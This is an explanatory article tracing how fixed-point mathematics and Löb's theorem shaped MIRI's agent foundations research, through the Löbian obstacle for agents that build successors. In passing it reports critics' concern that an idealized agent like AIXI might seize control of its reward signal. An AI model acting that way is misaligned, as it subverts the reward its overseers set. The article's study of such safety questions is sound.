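# How fixed-point and self-reference mathematics became a research program in AI safety

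## The mathematics of self-reference and fixed points

Agent foundations is a research program on idealized reasoning and decision-making. It developed mostly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. From about 2012, a small group there asked how a machine more capable than its makers could reason reliably about itself and about the successors it might build. They approached the question mathematically, using theorems that logicians and topologists had proved decades earlier. MIRI disbanded the team in 2024, but related work continues in 2026.

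Most of the borrowed theorems concern fixed points. A fixed point of a function is an input that the function maps to itself, as squaring maps 1 to 1. Self-reference quickly leads to fixed points. Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast that a candidate will win a share x of the vote, and some voters change their minds after reading it, so the candidate wins f(x) instead. The forecast is correct only if f(x) = x. Similarly, if an agent predicts its own behavior and then acts on the prediction, the prediction is correct only if it is a fixed point.

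Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, appears in MIRI's early papers more often than any other theorem. Patrick LaVictoire wrote an introduction to it for readers who wondered why. His short answer, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) reprints, is that the theorem shows in its simplest form the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

### Formal theories and the box

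A formal theory consists of a language with an exact grammar, a set of axioms, and rules of inference. A machine must be able to check whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier ones. A theory is consistent if no sentence and its negation both have proofs, and complete if, for every sentence, either it or its negation has a proof.

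The standard example is Peano Arithmetic, or PA, a theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has symbols for zero, "plus one", addition and multiplication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* presents PA as seven basic axioms together with induction, the principle that if a formula holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. Each formula has its own induction axiom, so there are infinitely many, but a mechanical procedure can check whether a given sentence is one of them. "PA ⊢ A", or "PA proves A", means that a proof of A from these axioms exists.

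The language of PA can refer only to numbers, not to sentences or proofs. In 1931 Kurt Gödel got around this by coding sentences and proofs as numbers. He gave each symbol a number, then coded a string of symbols as a product of successive primes, with the symbols' numbers as exponents. If "0" has the number 1 and "=" has the number 2, the string "0=0" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factoring 90 recovers the string. Proofs are lists of strings, so they can be numbered in the same way. Since checking a proof is mechanical, there is an arithmetical formula Proof(p, x) that holds exactly when p is the number of a PA proof of the sentence whose number is x. If ⌜A⌝ is the number of A, the sentence "there is a p such that Proof(p, ⌜A⌝)" expresses in pure arithmetic that A is provable. Logicians abbreviate this sentence as □A.

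PA ⊢ A and □A are easy to confuse. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for working mathematicians, Levine (2026) explains that PA ⊢ A is a claim people make about PA from outside, while □A is a sentence of arithmetic and can occur as a line in a PA proof. If A has a proof, then PA also proves □A, because confirming that a particular number codes a proof is a finite calculation. But if A has no proof, PA may well be unable to prove ¬□A (the sign ¬ means "not"), because that would require ruling out infinitely many numbers.

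### The diagonal lemma

The diagonal lemma is the source of self-reference in arithmetic. For any formula C(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that

PA ⊢ D ↔ C(⌜D⌝).

In words, D is provably equivalent to the statement that D has the property C. Gödel proved only the case he needed, and the general lemma seems to be due to Rudolf Carnap (1934).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* gives the full construction, which rests on substitution. Any number can replace x in a formula, including the formula's own number. Let B(x) be the formula "the sentence that results from putting the number x into formula number x has the property C". Let k be the number of this formula, and let D be the sentence B(k). Formula number k is B, so putting k into it yields B(k), which is D itself. Therefore D holds exactly when D has the property C, and since substitution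 is a calculation, PA proves the equivalence. Programmers know the same trick as a function that runs its input on itself. If g(x) = f(x(x)), then g(g) = f(g(g)), so g(g) is a fixed point of f.

D and C(⌜D⌝) are different sentences with different code numbers. The lemma guarantees only that they are equivalent, so the common paraphrase "D says of itself that it is C" overstates the result.

Suppose first that arithmetic had a truth formula, True(x), for which PA proved True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A. Applying the lemma with "not true" for C gives a sentence L for which PA proves L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝), a formal version of the ancient liar paradox. By supposition, PA also proves True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L, so it proves L ↔ ¬L, which is a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, it has no such formula. This is Alfred Tarski's theorem that a language of this kind cannot define its own truth. Gödel had run into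 a version of it in 1930 while trying to prove the consistency of analysis, and he then reworked his argument to avoid the notion of truth.

What he used in its place was provability, which arithmetic can express. With "not provable" for C, the lemma gives a sentence G such that

PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G.

If PA proved G, it would also prove □G, by the calculation above, and ¬□G, by the equivalence. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. If PA proved ¬G, it would prove □G, the statement that some number codes a proof of G. But it would also prove, for each particular number, that the number does not code a proof of G. Gödel ruled out this case by assuming something slightly stronger than consistency, that PA proves no false statement of the form "there is a number with property P", where P can be checked for any given number in finitely many steps. Under that assumption, PA proves neither G nor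 ¬G. This is the first incompleteness theorem. Adding G as an axiom does not remove the incompleteness, because the enlarged theory has its own Gödel sentence.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether the opposite sentence, one equivalent to its own provability (H ↔ □H), is provable. Neither answer leads to an obvious contradiction. Martin Löb showed in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955) that every such sentence is provable. The journal's referee, later revealed to be Henkin, suggested the more general statement now known as Löb's theorem.

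Again at the referee's suggestion, Löb's paper also includes a paradox in ordinary language that has the same structure as the proof. The Open Logic Project, a free logic textbook, uses Santa Claus as its example. Let X be the sentence "If X is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose X is true. Then the conditional holds, and since its first half is also true, Santa Claus exists. This shows that if X is true, then Santa Claus exists. That conditional is X itself, so X is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

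Tarski's theorem keeps this paradox out of arithmetic, where there is no formula for "true". There is one for "provable", though, and so the diagonal lemma supplies, for any sentence P, a genuine sentence Ψ equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then P". The argument about Santa Claus can then run inside PA. It needs three facts about the box, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists as Löb's derivability conditions:

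- D1. If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A.
- D2. PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3. PA ⊢ □A → □□A.

D1 holds by the same finite calculation as before. D2 holds because a proof of A → B, followed by a proof of A and one application of modus ponens, is a proof of B. D3 is D1 formalized and proved within PA.

Löb's theorem: if PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

Every line of the following proof is a theorem of PA.

1. □P → P. This is the assumption.
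2. Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P), by the diagonal lemma.
3. □(Ψ → (□Ψ → P)), by D1 from the left-to-right half of line 2.
4. □Ψ → □(□Ψ → P), by D2 from line 3.
5. □(□Ψ → P) → (□□Ψ → □P), an instance of D2.
6. □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □P), from lines 4 and 5.
7. □Ψ → □□Ψ, an instance of D3.
8. □Ψ → □P, from lines 6 and 7.
9. □Ψ → P, from lines 8 and 1.
10. Ψ, from line 9 and the right-to-left half of line 2.
11. □Ψ, by D1 from line 10.
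12. P, from lines 9 and 11.

The proof uses the assumption only at line 9. Lines 1 to 8 hold for any P, including false ones. The result answers Henkin's question: if H ↔ □H, then PA proves □H → H, and so it proves H.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where P is a contradiction, say 0 = 1. Since PA refutes 0 = 1, the sentence □(0=1) → 0=1 is equivalent to ¬□(0=1), the arithmetical statement that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves that statement, it also proves 0 = 1, so a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency. Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent in 1936, but he used a stronger principle of induction, which PA therefore cannot prove.

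Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA does not prove P. Then PA + ¬P is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem it does not prove its own consistency. PA + ¬P is consistent exactly when PA does not prove P, so its consistency can be written as ¬□P. Since PA + ¬P does not prove ¬□P, PA does not prove ¬P → ¬□P, or its contrapositive, □P → P.

### What a reasoner can trust

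No single sentence of PA can express that everything PA proves is true, because PA has no formula for truth. The nearest substitute is an infinite collection of sentences, □A → A, one for each sentence A, where □A means that A is provable in PA. Logicians call this collection the soundness schema or the reflection principle. Löb's theorem shows that PA proves □A → A only when it already proves A, in which case the conditional follows trivially.

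Goodstein's theorem states that certain sequences of whole numbers, which grow enormously, all eventually reach zero. The theorem is true, but Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove it. It follows that PA also fails to prove "if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem holds". □A means only that some number p satisfies Proof(p, ⌜A⌝), and PA's axioms do not guarantee that p is an ordinary whole number. The axioms hold of the ordinary whole numbers, but they also hold of structures that contain infinite "numbers" beyond all the ordinary ones. In such a structure p may be infinite, and it then corresponds to no proof that anyone could write down.

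A reasoner that believes exactly what PA proves will accept any sentence A after checking a PA proof of it. But if it knows only that such a proof exists, it cannot conclude A unless it could have proved A without that information. It therefore cannot assert in general that whatever it proves is true. People who trust PA usually accept the whole soundness schema, and the reasoner could do the same by adding the schema to its axioms. It would then be using a stronger theory than PA, however, and that theory could not prove its own soundness schema. The Löbian obstacle, which occupied MIRI's researchers from 2012, is this problem as faced by an agent that has to decide whether to build a successor whose future proofs it has not seen.

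PA proves a version of Löb's theorem about its own provability, □(□P → P) → □P. Adding this as an axiom to a basic logic of the box gives a system called GL, after Gödel and Löb. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that GL captures everything PA can prove about its own provability using only the box and the ordinary connectives. Unlike PA, GL has a procedure that decides whether any given formula is a theorem. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin found in 1975 that if p occurs in a formula only inside boxes, the formula has exactly one fixed point in GL, up to provable equivalence, and an algorithm computes it in a form free of self-reference. For "p is not provable", the algorithm gives "PA is consistent", so Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to that statement.

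### Fixed points in continuous spaces

The other family of theorems does not involve code numbers. By L. E. J. Brouwer's theorem, every continuous function from a set in n-dimensional space to itself has a fixed point if the set is closed (it includes its boundary), bounded and convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points).

In one dimension, a graph is enough to show that a fixed point exists. If a continuous function f maps the interval from 0 to 1 into itself, its graph starts on or above the diagonal line y = x, since f(0) is at least 0, and ends on or below it, since f(1) is at most 1. The graph has no breaks, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point f(x) = x. This argument does not show how to find the fixed point, and applying f repeatedly may not reach it. For example, f(x) = 1 − x has its fixed point at 1/2, but starting from 0.2 gives 0.8,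 then 0.2, then 0.8, forever.

A function that is not continuous may have no fixed point. Suppose f(x) is 1 for x below 1/2 and 0 from 1/2 on. The graph jumps across the diagonal, so f has no fixed point. Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 theorem deals with such jumps by letting the function take sets as values. If the value at 1/2 becomes the whole interval from 0 to 1, and f is otherwise unchanged, a vertical line fills the gap in the graph. The diagonal crosses that line, and 1/2 now belongs to its own image, which is what "fixed point" means for a set-valued function. Kakutani's theorem guarantees such a point on any closed, bounded, convex set, provided that the value at each point is a non-empty convex set and that the graph is closed, meaning that it contains the limits of its points. Without convex values, there may be no fixed point. If the value at 1/2 were only the pair of endpoints 0 and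 1, the graph would still be closed, but 1/2 would not be in its own image.

In a one-page argument, John Nash applied Kakutani's theorem to game theory in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950). Each player has finitely many pure strategies, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over them. Nash says that one combination of mixed strategies counters another if each player's strategy in the first is a best reply to the other players' strategies in the second. Sending each combination to the set of its counters gives a set-valued map. The sets are convex because mixing two best replies gives another best reply, and the graph is closed because payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities. By Kakutani's theorem, some combination therefore counters itself. Such a combination is called a Nash equilibrium, and no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

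A year later, Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) replaced that proof with one that uses Brouwer's theorem directly. Each player raises the probability of every pure strategy that would do better than the player's current average payoff, by an amount proportional to the advantage, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This adjustment is continuous, so it has a fixed point. At least one pure strategy that a player is using does no better than average, so it gets no increase. At a fixed point, rescaling leaves that strategy's probability unchanged, so none of the player's other strategies can have got an increase either. No strategy therefore beats the average for any player, and the combination is an equilibrium.

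The game of matching pennies shows why the probabilities are needed. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a penny from the second if the coins match and loses one if they differ. If both choose heads, the second player would do better by switching to tails. The first would then switch to tails too, the second would go back to heads, and the first would follow, returning them to where they started. This cycle covers all four combinations, so in each one a player would do better by switching. If the two players can predict each other perfectly, then no definite prediction of what they will both choose can be correct.

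If the players randomize, the first choosing heads with probability p and the second with probability q, the first player's expected winnings are (2p − 1)(2q − 1) pennies. The first player's best reply is p = 1 if q is above 1/2 and p = 0 if q is below 1/2. If q = 1/2, the winnings are zero whatever p is, so every p is a best reply. The second player's best replies follow the same pattern with 0 and 1 swapped. Each player's choice is a best reply to the other's only at p = q = 1/2. This solution is odd because neither player then has any reason to prefer 1/2 to another probability. It is singled out only because any other choice would restart the cycle.

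### Impossibility on one side, existence on the other

William Lawvere's fixed-point theorem of 1969 explains why the logical results tend to come out negative. *Lawvere's fixed point theorem*, an entry in the online mathematics reference nLab, treats Cantor's theorem on infinite sets, Alan Turing's halting theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem as instances of it. Bauer (2019) states the version for sets in *On fixed-point theorems in synthetic computability*: if e maps A onto the set of all functions from A to B, then every function f from B to B has a fixed point. The proof uses the function that sends a to f(e(a)(a)). Since e is onto, this function equals e(c) for some c. Applying it to c gives e(c)(c) = f(e(c)(c)), so e(c)(c) is a fixed point of f.

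This theorem says when fixed points must exist, but mathematicians mostly use its contrapositive: if some map from B to itself has no fixed point, then no such map e exists. For example, let B contain just "true" and "false". Negation swaps the two, so it has no fixed point and e cannot exist. This rules out anything that would supply such a map, such as a complete list of all sets of whole numbers or a program that decides whether any given program halts. Tarski's proof has the same structure.

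If 0 stands for false and 1 for true, negation is the function 1 − x. This function has no fixed point on the set {0, 1}, but it has one at 1/2 on the interval [0, 1], as Brouwer's theorem requires. The same difference recurs in much of the history of agent foundations. MIRI's researchers met their main obstacles where a question about an agent had to be answered yes or no, and from 2013 they got several of their main constructions by allowing probabilities in between and applying Kakutani's or Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

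The division is not perfect. Löb's theorem is also a way of getting proofs, since anyone who can prove □P → P can prove P, and the cooperating program FairBot, which Levine discusses, depends on this. The two families are also mathematically related. *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere* (McCallum, 2020) gives a generalization of Lawvere's theorem from which Brouwer's follows, given a suitable continuous map.

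A topological proof that a fixed point exists does not show that it is unique or give a way to compute it. In one of Nash's examples, two players each get 1 if they make the same choice and lose 10 if they do not. The equilibria are both choosing the first option, both choosing the second, and each tossing a fair coin, which loses each player 4.5 on average. Nash's theorem gives no reason to prefer one to another. For some continuous functions from the unit square to itself, a computer can evaluate the function to any accuracy, but no program can compute any of its fixed points.

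## 2000 to 2013: why self-improving AI seemed to need self-trust

MIRI dates its founding to 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, set it up with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The name refers to an idea that the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, summarizes his proposal that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, and would then find further improvements and quickly leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and later writers called it the singularity.

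The founders at first wanted to hasten it because they assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption, and by about 2003 the institute was working mainly on how to make such a machine safe. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) had already sketched the design of a benevolent, or "Friendly", AI.

The designers of an AI that rewrites itself can inspect only the first version. Each version builds the next, and if one builds a successor with slightly different goals, all later versions may inherit the error. Edge's short profile *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* gives "reflective decision theory" as an example of Yudkowsky's main concern. Such a theory would explain how an agent could keep rewriting its source code while its preferences stayed the same.

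### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher at the Swiss institute IDSIA, had already published a precise design for a self-rewriting program. His paper *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that may change any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the change is useful.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the environment, and a proof searcher. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the initial software (including the searcher itself) and whatever the designers know about the environment. They also define a utility function, a formula for what the machine should maximize. Schmidhuber's main example is the total reward that the machine can expect between the present time t and the end of its life at time T:

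u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)].

The program can contain a complete description of itself for the same reason that a program can print its own code.

1. The searcher writes a candidate program, "switchprog", that would rewrite the machine's code.
2. It looks for a proof that running switchprog now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Schmidhuber calls this statement the target theorem.
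3. If it finds a proof in time, the machine runs switchprog, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

A machine that leaves its code alone keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. The target theorem therefore compares switching now with every alternative the search might still find. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, meaning that running it has higher utility than waiting for an alternative. The proof need not calculate either utility exactly. For instance, if a rewrite would double the speed of part of the proof search, it may be enough to show that the change takes a negligible share of the machine's lifetime.

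The machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful, whether because its axioms are too weak or because the proof is too long for its time and memory. Schmidhuber did not think this mattered much, since without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But engineers routinely adopt changes that do well in tests, without proving anything about them.

His optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but it requires them to be true, because a consistent theory can prove false statements. For example, if PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem it stays consistent when we add the false axiom "PA is inconsistent".

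In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a LessWrong post introducing a draft paper, Yudkowsky (2013) called the criterion by which Schmidhuber's machine changes itself "underspecified". He considered how an agent with limited computing power might decide whether to modify itself. Such an agent cannot find the best possible modification, and accepting any modification that is good enough is too weak a rule.

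The target theorem specifies what the machine must prove, but not how it could prove it in the most important cases, where the new code will also change itself whenever it finds a suitable proof. To show that switching to such code is good, the present code must show that the later changes will be good too, even though those changes have not yet been determined. Schmidhuber considered it a strength of his design that a proof of the target theorem automatically covers all later modifications. The natural way to get such a proof is to show that the successor will make only changes it has proved useful, and that whatever it proves is true. If both versions use the same axioms, Löb's theorem prevents the present code from proving the second claim. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff tried to get around this Löbian obstacle in their paper.

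### Risks that add up

Yudkowsky argued for using proofs because small risks accumulate over many rewrites. Suppose an AI rewrites itself 1,000 times, and each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of avoiding disaster throughout is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 10,000 rewrites it is below 0.01%. In the discussion under his post, Yudkowsky spoke of a billion successive changes. For a 99% chance of avoiding disaster over that many changes, the risk per change could be no higher than about one in 100 billion.

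Tests could hardly establish such a low figure. If n independent tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so establishing this figure would take about 300 billion tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble the situations the AI later meets. Yudkowsky objected that every change of context breaks this kind of guarantee.

With proofs, the risk does not grow in the same way, because if the axioms are true, so is every theorem that follows from them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the axioms are wrong. An AI that makes only changes it has proved safe then has at least a 99% chance of avoiding a disastrous change, whether it makes ten changes or a billion. Yudkowsky thought proof was realistic because the first self-modifications would take place inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable. But the axioms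 must also define what counts as safe, or what the goal is. If that definition is wrong, every version of the AI will preserve the mistake, so the risk shared by all the changes could be large.

One reader pointed out that the risk per change need not stay constant. If it is 0.01 for the first change, 0.001 for the second, 0.0001 for the third and so on, the total risk stays below 2% however many changes are made. The outcome depends on how fast the risks shrink. If the nth change has a risk of 1/(n+1), the chance of surviving the first n changes is also 1/(n+1), which approaches zero, but if the risk is 1/(n+1)², the chance of survival never falls below one half. Another reader doubted that the risks would shrink fast enough without implausible amounts of outside help.

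Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in machine learning, suggested a way to control the total risk without logic. Benya Fallenstein, a central figure in MIRI's research from 2014, explained it in detail. Let X be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well things are going, where 0 is an irreversible catastrophe. Suppose the AI acts so that the expected future value of X is never below its present value. Since X is at most 1, its expected value at any later time is at most the probability that it is still above 0. That probability is therefore at least the present value of X. If X is now 0.99, the chance of ever reaching catastrophe is at most 1%, even though every step involves some risk.

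Fallenstein thought this mostly restated the goal, because it did not explain how to make X behave that way. Steinhardt replied that it did suggest an approach in which an AI takes a risk only if it expects to learn enough to reduce later risks by a corresponding amount. Yudkowsky could not see where the underlying statistical guarantees would come from. He granted that the eventual solution might not use theorems, but expected it to have "logic-like properties". The argument about accumulating risk is a good reason to look for a method that keeps failures from being independent, but a much weaker reason to think that the method must be proof.

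### Solving the unbounded problem first

The paper did not solve the problem for agents with limited computing power. Yudkowsky admitted that its content was very far from how a realistic AI would work, but he defended the approach by comparing it to chess.

A perfect chess player is easy to describe if computing power is unlimited. With a suitable rule for ending drawn games, there are finitely many possible games, so a program can label every final position as a win, a loss or a draw and then work backward. A position is won for the player to move if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. It is lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, and otherwise it is drawn. No real computer could finish this calculation. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, approximated it by looking a number of moves ahead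 and estimating the value of the positions it reached.

Yudkowsky argued that someone who could not describe even the perfect chess player would be too confused about chess to build a practical one. He concluded by analogy that anyone who cannot say how an agent with unlimited computing power could safely modify itself must be very far from building a real AI that does so.

The analogy works only if there is an ideal solution that practical systems can approximate. Chess has one because its rules define exactly what winning means. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he could not be certain self-modification had one, and there was already some evidence that it did not. His partial solutions relied on the fact that in logic, new premises never overturn an existing proof. But new evidence can make a probable statement improbable, so these solutions did not work for agents that reason with probabilities.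 Yudkowsky still considered it progress that he could now say exactly why they failed.

Jonah Sinick, a mathematician who had worked for the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that engineers seldom begin with an ideal solution. Early bridge builders faced an enormous number of possible designs, but they could rule out many at once by learning that a certain material was too weak for any bridge. Sinick expected AI to develop through similar experiments, and thought safety research would become much easier once people knew what the first general AI would look like.

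Yudkowsky replied that ideas often carry over from one design to another. His example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. Nobody can build AIXI, but critics had used it to state their objections to such an agent precisely, for instance that it might seize control of its reward signal.

### What kind of AI the arguments assume

Both arguments are about an AI that designs its own changes and chooses each one for its expected effects. They also assume that people can describe the AI and its goals formally enough to prove things about them. A Gödel machine, for example, needs axioms that specify how every instruction changes its memory.

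Steinhardt thought MIRI treated self-modification too much as a separate subject. He pointed out that almost any form of learning is self-modification, and that the algorithms of 2013 were already modifying themselves constantly. Another commenter answered that the important difference was whether an agent reasons about its own changes. Such an agent might foresee that new evidence will improve its decisions, or notice and correct small errors in how it revises its beliefs. On that view, self-trust matters for any sufficiently sophisticated agent, even one that never edits its source code.

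Sinick's doubts were about the formal description. He expected the first general AI to resemble a human mind, with many interacting specialized modules and no mathematically defined utility function. Because so many other designs were possible, he thought work on any one model was very unlikely to prove relevant. The most capable AI systems since then have been neural networks, which nobody can describe in the way a Gödel machine requires, and their developers judge changes mainly by testing. So far, this supports his doubts about formal description. His objection is weaker against Yudkowsky's claim that studying a simple model can clarify a problem that other systems share.

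### From LessWrong to the first workshop

Yudkowsky's "The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem" introduced many of his readers to the theorem in 2008 by explaining its proof in drawings. The following year he launched LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, where decision theory soon became a popular subject. Contributors often discussed how a program should play against an exact copy of itself. The copy will do whatever the program does, so the program has to work out what follows from its own output. Wei Dai, Vladimir Slepnev and others developed decision theories for such cases. Some of these theories used agents that search for proofs about their own code, which gave contributors another reason to study Löb's theorem.

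In October 2011 Yudkowsky presented the self-trust problem in a talk, "Open Problems in Friendly Artificial Intelligence", at the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. *Official videos from the Singularity Summit*, a LessWrong thread, quotes other problems from his list, including finding a theory of logical uncertainty for agents with limited time and deriving a utility function from a realistic model of a person's decisions. A commenter complained that several of the problems were just parts of the general problem of maximizing utility.

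Potential donors were asking what the institute had produced. In an interview, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky asked Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who supported the institute, whether its papers or tools were likely to help make AI friendly (GiveWell, 2011). Tallinn said he knew little about its research output. He thought its most important contribution, by far, was pointing out the problem.

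On May 11, 2012, Karnofsky published a long critique on LessWrong, *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*. He argued that the institute's claims about the importance of its work were wrong and poorly supported, and that it might be making an AI catastrophe more likely. He questioned whether its staff and organization were suited to the task. He also rejected the argument that people should donate even if the institute had only a small chance of being right. GiveWell did not recommend the institute, but Karnofsky said his views could change.

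Karnofsky's main technical objection was that an AI could be a tool instead of an agent. Google Maps calculates and displays a route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. A far more capable system could likewise give advice without acting on it, which would reduce the need for a theory of agents with stable goals. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky replied that getting the mathematics right would not be much easier for a tool than for an agent, though he did not deny that a tool might be somewhat safer. A system administrator added that tools tend to turn into agents. Once one of his programs answered a question reliably, he gave it the power to act with as little human input as possible.

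Luke Muehlhauser, who had joined the institute in September 2011 and soon became its executive director, accepted much of the criticism in a response that Karnofsky printed above the critique. He wrote that the complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. When he first phoned the institute's advisors, most told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

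Muehlhauser also wanted clearer statements of the research problems. *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* (2012) proposed that Yudkowsky spend a month writing them up for LessWrong and that a team then present them in academic form. *So You Want to Save the World*, Muehlhauser's earlier survey of open problems, mentions Claude Shannon's work on information and Andrei Kolmogorov's on complexity as precedents for making vague ideas exact.

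The institute held its first research workshop in November 2012, with four participants. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff worked on their paper about self-modification with Paul Christiano, a graduate student in theoretical computer science, and Mihály Bárász, a mathematician. The workshop also led to a way of assigning probabilities to statements about truth that partly avoids Tarski's theorem. Muehlhauser wrote in *Greetings from The Executive Director* that the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers and several other professional mathematicians commented on a draft of this result within hours of its going online.

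### The turn to mathematics

In early 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It had already handed its training in rational thinking to a separate organization, the Center for Applied Rationality, and Singularity University had acquired the Singularity Summit. After consulting more than 20 outside advisors, MIRI (2013) announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

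MIRI gave mostly practical reasons for this choice. Good research on AI strategy was hard to buy, because few people knew enough to do it and much of the existing analysis was unwritten. Philosophical problems, such as how to extrapolate human values, were so confusing that nobody could yet state them precisely. Mathematicians could quickly understand a well-defined problem, and might work on it whether or not they shared MIRI's concerns about AI. MIRI also thought that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to develop the technical theory. These reasons explain why MIRI expected to make progress on mathematical problems, but they don't show that the problems easiest to state precisely mattered most for safety.

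Workshops became MIRI's main way of doing research. The second, in April 2013, had 12 participants, and MIRI expected each later workshop to have four to eight and cost about $5,000. It preferred workshops to hiring, partly because it was short of money. It could also find out cheaply how best to produce this kind of research by varying the participants and the structure. Tutorials introduced participants to the open problems. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, 227 people sent serious applications between June and December. MIRI had judged 60 of them promising by the time of the review, and 23 of those attended a workshop in 2013. About half of the 23 had little or no previous contact with MIRI.

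Yudkowsky saw the workshops as part of a larger plan. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record of an October discussion with Karnofsky and others, he said that civilization did not seem to be dealing with the problem of friendly AI on its own, so MIRI had to find people who could identify all the theoretical problems in the way of solving it, and enough money to pay them.

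When Yudkowsky posted the draft on self-modification in June 2013, one reader was impressed that MIRI was finally publishing technical research. The reader wrote that a year earlier MIRI had seemed to be stalling and spending its money on popular science books and Harry Potter fan fiction, which Yudkowsky was writing at the time.

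## 2012 to 2015: the Löbian obstacle and agents that build successors

In their 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treated self-modification as a special case of building a successor, because an agent that rewrites its own code in effect builds a new agent and hands control to it. They called an agent "tiling" if its decision rule lets it build a successor with the same rule and goal, which can then build another, and so on, like identical tiles covering a floor.

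### Where the parent's proof breaks down

Each of the simple agents in the draft has a goal G (for example, that a certain valve stays shut), a list of possible actions, and a theory T that contains PA and describes the agent's surroundings. The agent takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action leads to G. If it finds no proof, it does nothing, which counts as harmless in the formalism.

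Suppose such an agent, the parent, is thinking of building a successor that uses the same theory and the same rule. Building is itself an action, so the parent first needs a proof in T that it leads to G. The parent does not know what the successor will do, but it can read the successor's code. If do(b) is the sentence "the successor takes action b", the natural proof goes like this:

1. The successor takes an action b only if T proves do(b) → G. (The parent can establish this from the code.)
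2. Suppose the successor takes b. Then T proves do(b) → G.
3. What T proves is true, so do(b) → G.
4. The successor takes b, so G.

The parent cannot use this argument, although most people would accept it, because line 3 relies on the soundness schema for T and the parent is reasoning in T. By Löb's theorem, T proves "if do(b) → G is provable, then do(b) → G" only for those actions where it already proves do(b) → G. Because of this limit, known as the Löbian obstacle, the parent would have to go through the successor's possible actions one at a time and prove of each that it leads to the goal or that the successor will not take it.

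A parent that could work out all of its successor's actions in advance would gain little from building one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted parents to reason only about "every action the successor takes", without working out which actions those will be. They called this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had remarked that it is hard to write about characters more intelligent than their author. The Löbian obstacle also affects an agent that does not try to improve itself. Leaving its code alone and acting again later amounts to building an identical successor, and the agent cannot justify that either.

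The rule could be loosened so that an action is acceptable if it leads to the goal or if T proves that it is acceptable. A parent could then accept whatever its successor had proved acceptable, but it would also approve every other action, including opening the valve. The new definition lets T prove, for any action, that if the action is provably acceptable, then it is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that the action is acceptable.

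### Trust that runs out

The parent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T+1 be T together with the soundness schema for T, let T+2 be T+1 together with the schema for T+1, and so on. An agent that reasons in T+5 can run the four-line proof for a successor that reasons in T+4. That successor can build one that uses T+3, and so on, but the fifth successor uses T and cannot build another agent that uses T.

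A designer could start with T+1,000,000, or with a theory that combines T+n for every whole number n. With the combined theory, the first successor must still use some particular T+n, and the countdown starts from there. Mathematicians can continue the sequence of theories through the infinite ordinals, but every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so the countdown always ends.

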